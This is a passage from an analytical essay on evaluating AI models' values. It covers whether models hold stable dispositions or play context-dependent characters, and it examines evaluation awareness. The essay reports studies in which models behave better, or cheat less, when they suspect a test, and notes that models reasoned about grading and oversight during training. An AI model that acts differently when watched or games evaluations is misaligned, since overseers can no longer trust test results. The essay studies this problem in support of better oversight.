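when the question favours neither value. Grok-4 has a θ of 3.69 for "dramatic craft" and −3.41 for "narrative restraint", so it should favour the former 99.9% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, the values are 1.71 and −0.02, which gives 85%. On questions left out of the estimation, the rankings predicted which value would win in 88.1% of cases for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% by chance. They also partly predicted behaviour in longer conversations, in a small test with 20 pairs of values. Some models evidently have more stable priorities than others.

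The rival view is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of author, and the context selects which character it plays. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, all five models moved towards countries of the Global South when writing a vlog and towards the Global North when they had no task. Noise would not push every model in the same direction. The blogger thezvi, in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, has a similar concern that observers in model welfare interviews may mistake one "mask out of many" for the true model.

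The two views lead to different training targets. Suppose a model picks the benevolent action 80% of the time as an adviser, 75% as an email agent and 40% as a writer of online posts. If the model has one disposition, the average of 65% estimates it, and the developer can train in whichever format gives the cleanest score and then check for transfer. If the model plays three characters, the average describes none of them. The developer then has to decide which characters matter, train and test each one, and look for prompts that bring out others. The developer also can't treat a question without context as a neutral baseline. In the experiment on outcomes, that format produced some of the most unusual rankings.

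The evidence fits a mixture of the two, since broad priorities look stable but finer trade-offs don't. Training effects are also mixed. The beliefs that Wu and colleagues trained into models weakened when the prompt no longer described an ordinary person, but much of the effect remained. Jagadeesh and colleagues found gains across dozens of evaluations, which suggests that training can change behavior in many contexts at once.

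A developer doesn't have to settle the dispute in advance, because the model-by-format variance shows how much a given score depends on context. Until that evidence is available, it is safer to assume the model has several characters. The developer may run some unnecessary tests as a result, but wrongly assuming a single disposition may leave people using a character that nobody has tested.

### What all the tests have in common

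Even when test formats vary widely, the model may be able to tell that they are all tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a general decline in the properties that make AI systems easy to oversee. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in 96% of runs of one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

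A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure, which counts an audit transcript only if the model's internal states link the awareness to a concrete choice. On this measure, Anthropic reported 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company says almost nothing about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

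Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test of whether agents respect warnings and in roughly similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. Runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed the test's purpose, and 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling the models that they were being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling them the right purpose or a wrong one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

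Other evidence points the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on a single task that tempts a model to cheat. When the task included a line saying that the environment measures agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. *SayDo* (2026) tests models on robot control. In hazardous runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely 24% of the time when it voiced suspicion of a test and 39% of the time when it didn't. However, greater general caution in some runs could explain both the suspicion and the safer behaviour, and *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes.

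Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test isn't enough to establish how often it is aware of being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's silence about a test is no evidence that it is unaware of it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work that detected the distinction between tests and real use in models' activations, even when it had little connection to what the models wrote. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that a model's ability to detect a test doesn't always match any change in its behaviour.

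### Why agreement between tests can't settle the matter

The toy model needs one more term to represent this problem. Let c be the effect on the score when a model takes the situation for a test:

score in test j = d + a_j + c

score in real use = d + a_0

Here d is again the disposition, a_j is the habit in format j, and a_0 is the habit in real use. The difference between two tests is a_i − a_j, so c cancels out and comparing tests cannot reveal it. If training raises c by 0.3 and changes nothing else, the score rises by 0.3 in every test, including the reserved ones. The transfer ratio is 1.0, even though behaviour in real use has not changed. People could discover the moralising grader's mistake by reading the answers, but that would not work here because the answers in the tests really are better.

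Comparing tests that a model recognises at different rates gives some information about how recognition affects its score. Suppose the model recognises one test in 80% of runs and scores 0.86, and recognises another in 20% of runs and scores 0.74. If nothing else differs, recognition raises the score by 0.12/0.6 = 0.2 points, and the score without it would be 0.70. But this calculation assumes that the developer can detect recognition that the model doesn't mention, and that the tests are otherwise equivalent. Both assumptions are hard to defend.

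A better remedy is to make the tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that in simulated deployment, three measures of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 were within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real use, much closer than in traditional evaluations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that in such simulations, a model continues real conversations with identifying details removed, while another model imitates the responses of any tools. It warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation, and that a test which seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Real use is the most direct comparison, but it may never include rare and dangerous situations.

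Tests that misjudge the level of good behaviour can still be useful for comparing models. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A developer shouldn't expect this to hold once a model has trained on the test score, because training can change c. Training for other purposes may change it too. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about grading and oversight during some reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities.

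### Training models to cooperate with evaluations

Some researchers would accept that models recognise tests and train them to behave the same way in tests as elsewhere. They fine-tune a model on synthetic documents that encourage it to show evaluators its usual behaviour. They argue mainly that tests become harder to hide as models improve, whereas a motive to cooperate may not become harder to instil. They also argue that a model can cooperate without good values in general, much as a jailbreak can make a model do something in one context that it would refuse elsewhere. In most of their early experiments, the training greatly reduced the difference in behaviour between runs in which a model voiced awareness of a test and runs in which it didn't.

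But the method failed in a few models, and the experiments could detect only awareness that models put into words. Critics doubt that a cooperative habit would last in a highly capable model whose other training works against it. Anthropic's constitution already encourages Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 suggests that this isn't enough.

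Training on a value score also conflicts with training a model to cooperate with tests. A cooperative model behaves badly in a test if it would behave badly in real use, but training on the score rewards good behaviour in tasks that often look like tests. If the developer does the cooperation training first, later training on the score may undo it. If the developer does the cooperation training afterwards, it may change the model's behaviour again, so the developer has to test and release that final version.

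Cooperation training is worth trying in areas such as everyday chat and programming, where a developer can compare the results with real use. In the rare situations where the developer can't make this comparison, they would have to trust that the model is cooperating, which is as hard to verify as the value itself.
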